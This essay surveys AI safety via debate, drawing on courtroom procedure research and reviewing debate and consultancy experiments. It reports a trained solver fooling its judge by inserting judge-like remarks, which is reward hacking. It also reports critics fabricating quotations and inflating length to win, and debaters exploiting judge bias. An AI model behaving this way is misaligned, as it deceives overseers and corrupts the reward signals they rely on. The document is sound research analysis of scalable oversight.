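In 1972 John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind tested whether adversarial presentation protects a decision-maker against bias. College students had to decide whether a man in a tavern brawl had used lawful force in self-defence. They heard fifty short statements of fact, half in his favour and half against. The researchers had led half of the students to expect that he was guilty. In the adversarial version, one person read the prosecution's twenty-five statements and another read the defence's. In the non-adversarial version, a single person read all fifty, still grouped by side.

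The form of presentation made no statistically significant difference for students without the planted expectation. Biased students were significantly more likely to find the man guilty when one person presented everything. The gap was widest partway through, when they had heard only the statements against him.

Damaška accepted these results but denied that they showed anything about finding the truth. Nobody had established whether the man's response was lawful, so the students who followed their bias may have been right. A procedure that counteracts an expectation of guilt should convict fewer innocent people, but it could make more mistakes overall by acquitting more guilty ones. The evidence was also perfectly balanced, and Damaška suspected that the effect might disappear if the students had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt.

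Damaška also doubted that the experiment had compared the two systems. The defining feature of an inquisitorial trial is that the fact-finder asks the questions, but the students only listened in both versions. They didn't weigh any evidence either, since they apparently took every statement as true. He thought this was more like hearing closing arguments than hearing witnesses.

That last objection may make the experiment more relevant to AI debate, where the judge also mostly listens. The experiment suggests that splitting the presentation between two speakers can help counter a judge's prior expectations. But a judge in an AI debate can't assume that the statements are true, and most of the judge's job is to work out which ones are false.

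In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973), the same researchers examined the claim that partisan attorneys find more facts. They had 104 first-year law students play attorneys in a similar case, in which a man knocked his friend to the floor and the friend stabbed him with a piece of glass. The students could buy facts in five rounds, at a price that rose as they bought more, and then chose which facts to pass on to the court. Partisan attorneys had a client and were told that their pay depended partly on the verdict. Neutral attorneys were told to help the court decide fairly and accurately. The researchers also set the share of favourable facts each student found at 25%, 50% or 75%.

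Partisans searched harder only when they were losing. When 25% of the facts were favourable, they bought 26 on average, against about 20 for neutral attorneys. When the facts were balanced or mostly favourable, there was no significant difference. Pairs of partisans also didn't give the court a larger total number of distinct facts than other pairs did. The mix of facts, however, depended heavily on who was presenting them:

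| Facts found (for side A – for side B) | Both attorneys neutral | Only A's attorney partisan | Both attorneys partisan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | about 50–50 | 60–40 | about 50–50 |
| 25–75 | about 25–75 | 33–67 | 36–64 |

The averages roughly account for the 36%. When both attorneys were partisan, the one with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts, about 7 of them favourable, while the one with the stronger case bought 17, about 13 of them favourable. If each presents only the favourable facts, the weaker side supplies about 35% of what the court hears, although only 25% of the facts support it.

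Lind and colleagues thought the weaker side's extra searching could be useful because the facts that turn up early in an investigation may be unrepresentative by chance, and more searching partly corrects for that. But they acknowledged that if the early facts are representative, the court will underestimate the stronger case. In the experiment, the extra searching distorted the evidence, since the researchers had fixed the true proportion of the facts at 25%. Whether this would have led to worse decisions is unknown, because the experiment ended before anyone reached a verdict.

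According to Crombag's *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (2003), Thibaut and Walker later concluded from their research that adversarial procedure is better both at establishing facts and at combating bias. The 1972 and 1973 experiments don't support the claim about facts. Crombag also reports that participants consistently preferred adversarial procedures, whichever procedure their own country used, but people may like having an advocate for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

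### Why verdicts are hard to check

It is hard to settle the question by looking at real trials, because there is seldom an independent way to find out what happened. DNA testing is a partial exception. By November 2011 it had cleared at least 278 people whom American courts had convicted of serious crimes, almost all of them rapes and murders, according to Findley. These cases prove that courts convict innocent people, but not how often, since most crimes leave no DNA that could identify the culprit. They also don't show whether an inquisitorial court would have done better.

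Comparisons between countries tend to rely on weaker measures. In a 2019 report for the charity Toynbee Hall, Richard Lomax credited inquisitorial systems with higher conviction rates and less imprisonment. Thomas questioned why a high conviction rate should count as a success. The claim about imprisonment also fit the figures poorly. In January 2020, Ireland, which has an adversarial system, had about 82 prisoners per 100,000 people, below the European average of 124, while England and Wales had about 139.

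To get round the problem, Damaška suggested filming a staged crime, showing the film to witnesses, and then holding adversarial and inquisitorial trials before both biased and unbiased fact-finders. Researchers could compare each fact-finder's conclusions with the film, and could plant a lying witness to see how much the lies distort those conclusions. AI researchers can do something similar much more cheaply by holding debates on questions whose answers they already know.

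Courts sacrifice some accuracy for other aims, so even a perfect record of their errors would need careful interpretation. Attorney-client privilege keeps relevant conversations out of evidence so that people can speak freely to their lawyers. Time limits on lawsuits stop disputes from going on forever. American courts may exclude reliable evidence if the police violated someone's privacy to get it. The requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt lets some guilty people go free to protect the innocent, so a jury that acquits someone it thinks is probably guilty has followed its instructions. The judge in an AI debate usually has the simpler task of deciding which answer is better supported, so some of the courts' wrong verdicts are not evidence against debate.

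### Borrowing the rules of evidence

Courts also exclude some evidence to be more accurate. On this basis, *Parallels between AI safety by debate and evidence law* proposes banning or screening certain arguments in AI debates. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who has held legal and policy roles at OpenAI, published the post on the forum LessWrong on 20 July 2020.

The US Federal Rules of Evidence start by letting almost everything in. Evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable, and relevant evidence is admissible unless some rule excludes it. O'Keefe argues that many of the exceptions exist because fact-finders are fallible:

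- Rule 403 lets a trial judge exclude evidence if the danger of misleading the jury, confusing the issues or creating unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value.
- Rule 404 limits arguments from character, such as that a defendant probably started this fight because he is a violent person.
- Rule 609 limits the use of a witness's past convictions to attack the witness's credibility.
- Rules 801 and 802 limit the use of statements that people made outside court.

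An ideal reasoner wouldn't need most of these rules, because it could give weak evidence little weight. Their existence suggests that lawyers don't trust the opposing side to undo the harm weak evidence does every time, even though it can object and reply. This raises a difficulty for the original debate proposal, which relies on the opponent's reply to undo that harm.

A commenter asked why anyone should think the rules had evolved towards truth. They might have evolved to serve the legal system's other purposes, and the people who changed them could have been wrong about which evidence misleads juries. O'Keefe replied that truth is the rules' stated goal, and that this goal explains both the generous standard for admitting evidence and most of the exceptions to it. In O'Keefe's view, the legal system mostly pursues its other aims elsewhere, such as through time limits and the standard of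 proof. Privileges do serve those other aims, and courts interpret them narrowly for that reason.

This answers the first half of the doubt better than the second. Rules can aim at truth and still rest on mistaken beliefs about jurors, and courts rarely find out which verdicts were wrong. AI researchers, however, could test the rules by holding the same debates with and without a ban on, say, attacks on the opponent's character, and comparing how often judges answer correctly.

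Another reader called the idea "eminently sensible" but warned that evidence law is specialised to questions of guilt and innocence. The federal rules also cover civil lawsuits, but a dispute about a mathematical proof or a piece of software would raise problems that no court has had to consider. Screening would also be harder than in court. A trial judge applying Rule 403 has to recognise that an argument is misleading. If the debaters understand the subject better than any human, the person or model screening their arguments may have as much trouble with this as the debate's judge. A flat ban on a recognisable type of argument would be easier to enforce.

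### Which failings would carry over

O'Keefe wrote about AI debate, but Frank, Frankel, Langbein and Damaška wrote about courts, so applying their doubts to AI is an inference. Some of the courts' failings look easier to avoid in AI debate. Two copies of one model have much the same ability and knowledge, so neither is at the disadvantage of a defendant whose lawyer never investigated. In self-play, one model also argues both sides. Findley proposed a similar arrangement for people, in which lawyers from a single office would alternate between prosecuting and defending, and both sides would share in guiding the investigation.

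Omissions should also be less of a problem in AI debate than in court. Damaška notes that both parties to a case may prefer to keep something from the fact-finder. In a zero-sum debate, the debaters have no shared reason to stay silent, though the debate will still leave out anything neither of them knows.

Training can coach a debater because it is a very long rehearsal, even though nobody can warn an earlier copy of the debater about the particular challenge that comes later. A debater that has defended thousands of false answers may resemble the liars who became more believable with each interview. Unlike most cross-examiners, its opponent has had just as much practice at exposing false answers, but the judge hasn't improved at the same rate.

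The fact-finder's own limitations are the hardest to remove. Damaška points out that people need different things to understand a case, and that a passive fact-finder can't ask the question that would clear it up. The debate game could let judges ask questions, but they might then form theories too early, which adversarial trials are meant to prevent. Bias is harder to fix. Eli Tyre's *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate* (2022) compares debate to an efficient market for lollipops whose buyers all expect to enjoy them three times as much as they will. Competition still pushes the price down to the cost of production, but producers make far too many lollipops. Similarly, competition between debaters produces the most persuasive arguments, which needn't be the true ones if the judge is biased, and stronger debaters would exploit that bias more thoroughly.

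Francis Jervis, a social scientist, made a related objection in *OpenAI on why we need social scientists*, a forum thread about the 2019 essay *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. In that essay, Irving and Amanda Askell proposed studying debate with human participants. Jervis compared debate to Kleros, an online dispute-resolution scheme in which jurors in effect bet that their votes will match the other jurors'. Training an AI system on human verdicts similarly rewards it for anticipating those verdicts. It may become a good "case outcome predictor", like the programs that forecast the results of lawsuits, but nobody thinks those programs have learned ethics. Jervis also imagined a self-driving car trained to crash in whichever way would cost its owner least in court. The car's choices might often match local morality, but only by coincidence.

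The objection is strongest for questions of value, which were Jervis's main concern, because a judge's verdict on them may reflect one culture's assumptions and the debate doesn't end in a claim that can be checked. For factual questions, predicting the verdict is harmless as long as the judge usually gets the answer right after hearing both sides. But if judges repeatedly make the same mistake, a debater can win by learning that mistake, and its training gives it no reason to do anything else.

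## Do debates lead weaker judges to the right answer?

Debate might help good judges and harm bad ones. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell compare debate to an amplifier. If a judge drops a bias once someone points it out, debates will make the verdicts less biased. If the judge welcomes anything that confirms the bias, the debaters will learn to supply it. Debate would then work only for judges above some threshold of ability. They call this "only intuition", and they didn't know whether people are above the threshold. The threshold might also vary so much between questions that even strong judges often fall below it.

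Experts at OpenAI tried a few informal debates in which one expert lied. The first was about whether P probably equals BPP, the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly if it may use random numbers and occasionally make a mistake. The layperson who judged the debate misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The layperson had said little, and the honest expert didn't notice the misunderstanding, so never corrected it.

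In another debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a hard logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout. The liar described a supposedly fast algorithm. The honest expert used a sentence from Wikipedia to argue that the algorithm broke a basic rule of quantum mechanics. This judge and everyone who later read the transcript identified the liar. Two debates prove little, but the first failed in the way Damaška feared a trial might, with a silent fact-finder whose confusion nobody could see.

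Experiments with people can also overstate the advantage of honesty in a debate. Irving and Askell built a game in which two players argue over whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. The honest player usually won. But a judge could ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. This works because people find it hard to invent details that quickly, which may not be true of an AI system.

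### Stories the judge can't read

Most of the early experiments used multiple-choice questions about long stories. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people who knew a passage write arguments for a right and a wrong answer. Other people, who hadn't read the whole passage, then tried to choose the right one. They weren't significantly more accurate than people who answered without seeing the arguments, and adding a second round of counterarguments didn't help either.

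Julian Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 with skilled human debaters from New York University. The judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. They were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. Debate did not have this advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

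In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used stronger AI debaters and compared judges who saw a debate with judges who had neither the story nor a debate. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for AI judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found the same in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, where they trained each debater against copies of itself.

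These are large gains, but hiding the story from the judge creates a problem that is unusually easy to solve. The judge lacks a fact, and a debater can supply it by quoting a sentence that the judge can read as well as anyone. A lawyer who shows a jury a signed contract helps in the same way. It is much less clear that a debate can help a judge who has all the relevant facts but can't follow the reasoning, which is the harder problem that more intelligent AI systems would pose.

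A Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton tested both kinds of disadvantage in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). Weaker AI models judged debates between stronger ones on reading questions, mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the consultant had to defend a randomly chosen answer. Debate also beat having the judge answer without help when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but the results were mixed when there was no hidden text.

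### Why consultancy is easy to beat

In most of these experiments, a coin flip decides which answer the consultant defends, so consultancy is like a trial with only one lawyer, who argues the wrong side half the time. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that many of the judges' mistakes in Michael's human consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A judge can therefore do better with debate than with consultancy, but no better than they would without advice.

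An AI judge that trusts consultants makes consultancy even easier for debate to beat. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a 2024 talk, the judge in one earlier experiment believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If the consultant is right only half the time, such a judge can be right at most 60% of the time, however good the arguments are.

A developer could skip the debate and ask an AI system for its own best answer, which will usually be right far more than half the time on questions the system understands. To be worth the trouble, debate should produce right answers more often than both this approach and the judge working alone.

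Many debate experiments make one side defend a false answer, so they only measure how well the judge can spot it. They can't show whether debaters who choose their own answers would learn to choose true ones. Kenton's team let debaters and consultants choose their answers, and wrong answers convinced judges less often in debate than in consultancy.

Models assigned to defend a false answer may also do it badly. Developers train most AI models to be truthful, and some refuse to defend a false answer or drift towards the true one. The honest side then wins more easily than it would against a debater that had learned to lie well.

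### Judges who start with an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested whether debate helps people who already have strong beliefs. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. Each judge first said whether a claim was true, then went through three rounds of debate or consultancy and answered again. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, each with an assigned side and sources to cite. The judges could ask questions.

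Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy changed it from 61.4% to 60.0%. The 15.2-point improvement that the paper reports for people with mainstream views is the gap between the two methods. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9 points, and consultancy lowered it by about 7.5. Sceptics gained 7 points from debate and 5 from consultancy, and the difference between their final scores under the two methods wasn't statistically significant.

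Judges' accuracy in consultancy depended heavily on which answer the consultant defended. Combining the paper's figures for each case gives an accuracy of about 84% when the consultant defended the true answer and about 37% when it defended the false one. Accuracy in debate falls between the two. A more honest consultant would have to be right only about 70% of the time for consultancy to match debate, assuming judges trusted it exactly as much as they trusted this one.

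The judges' gain of 6.9 points over their own first answers is better evidence for debate, though some of it might come from looking at the claim a second time. The judges remained overconfident. Their Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the truth, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, compared with 0.25 for someone who always said 50%.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments without the hidden sources. They involved 507 people and covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Each participant chose between two more specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5,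 and chose again. The debaters had assigned sides and three turns of up to 100 words.

Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, a statistically significant improvement. With consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. But the debate judges began below the 50% that guessing would give, so a debate that only confused them into guessing would also have raised their score. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged debates and 80 had a consultant. With groups this small, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing or than the consultancy group's final score.

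The AI judges started from a very different position. Without any planted beliefs, most already knew the answers:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

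Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B are statistically significant. The paper's title is too sweeping, because one AI judge clearly improved and a model that starts at 93% has little to correct. Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold true or false beliefs, which lowered most of their starting scores to about 50%. Debate then significantly improved only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 7 and 10 points. This result is hard to apply to real beliefs, because a model that sticks to an assigned false belief may just be following instructions.

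The collapse of Gemma, a small model, fits the idea of a threshold. But the human judges started with a lower score than Gemma and improved, so the relevant ability can't simply be knowing the answer beforehand. It may be closer to noticing when an argument is bad.

### Several judges at once

Irving and Askell suggested teams of judges, citing Condorcet's jury theorem. Under the theorem, a majority vote of independent judges is right more often than a single judge if each judge is usually right, and less often if each is usually wrong. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, group votes among people were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 65.3%.

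Discussing the debate in groups, as a jury does, did not make people more accurate; their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did worse when they had to agree, falling from 49.0% to 44.0%, and judges in the minority gave in more than half the time. When they didn't have to agree, minority judges who were right switched to the wrong answer more often than those who were wrong switched to the right one. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from different models, which rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Copies of one model may be too similar to correct each other.

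### Debate as a source of rewards

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal measured how accurate a judge's rewards would be, without training any models. A stronger model answered a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model that saw the whole problem judged whether the answer was correct. The comparison with consultancy was fairer than usual because the consultant defended its own answer.

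Debate raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to how well the judge handles right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers, which is useful in training because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

In the other two pairings, debate made no difference. In both, the critic was hardly better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the work much less once the critic had spoken. The judge summarised the critic's opinion like a witness's testimony instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the results suggest checking, before using debate, whether the critic is clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and whether the judge will verify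 the critic's claims.

More rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. The critic could also agree, and both sides could win, so the setup was more like asking for a second opinion than holding an adversarial debate.

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated the effect of training by generating many answers and favouring those that persuaded the judge. On some programming tasks this made the answers more persuasive but less accurate, and adding a critic reversed the decline in accuracy. Favouring the most persuasive criticisms as well had no measurable benefit, but the experiment covered only 28 questions and could easily have missed a small benefit.

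In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) actually trained a Gemini model through debate. The model solved competition mathematics problems and also played the critic, while a weaker Gemini model judged whether each solution was correct. The solver chose its own answer and the judge could see the problem, so this setup is much closer to the 2018 proposal than the reading experiments were. However, the critic earned a reward for getting the solution rejected, even when the solution was correct.

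When the judge worked without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool it by inserting remarks written to look like the judge's. About 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge mostly kept its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and the solver's accuracy didn't fall after its peak.

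Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with debate, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without it. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, because a developer without the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

They also instructed the solver to give wrong answers. It obeyed at first, once writing that it "was supposed to give a wrong answer", but learned during training to ignore the instruction because correct solutions won more often. This is some evidence that debate rewards honesty, but the solver also learned to ignore the instruction when there was no critic. Training a model to ignore an instruction is also probably easier than removing a goal it has learned.

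The critics were less honest. In preliminary runs with no word limit, they wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because length swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues had to cap criticisms at between 50 and 150 words, which also left less room to explain a subtle mistake. With a deliberately weakened judge, critics made up quotations from the solution and used capital letters for emphasis. A round of rebuttal helped this judge, and the solver's answers improved despite the dishonest criticism.

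Training the critic seemed to matter in this experiment. Fixed critics did no better than no critic, whereas Arcadia Alignment had found a fixed critic good enough. The results may differ because full training gives the solver far more opportunity to find arguments that a fixed critic can't answer.

### Letting the advisers agree

An alternative to debate is to let the AI systems change their minds. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) borrow a method for this from human mediation in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two AI advisers who disagree look for the premise or step they disagree on, and after each exchange either may adopt the other's answer. A weaker AI judge reads the discussion and decides. The researchers used 620 very difficult questions that exactly one of the two advisers had answered correctly. In the debate version, each adviser had to keep defending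 its original answer.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who don't interact | 57.0% |
| Collaborative discussion | 62.1% |
| Stronger adviser alone | 64.6% |

The 12.9% advantage over debate that Jiang and colleagues describe is in percentage points, and the relative advantage is about 26%. The advantage averaged 4.3 points with one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and 21.3 points with the other, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

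Judges did better here with debate than alone, but they seem to have learned almost nothing from the debates about which adviser to believe. One of the two advisers was always right, so tossing a coin between them would have given 50%. The judges would have done better to read two separate explanations, and better still to accept the stronger adviser's answer, if they had known which one that was.

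The collaborative method avoids this difficulty mainly because it leaves the judge little to decide. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted their shared answer more than 99% of the time, almost always doing so even when that answer was wrong. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers generally follow instructions and reason in good faith. Debate was designed for cases where nobody can be sure of that and two advisers who agree may both be misleading the judge.
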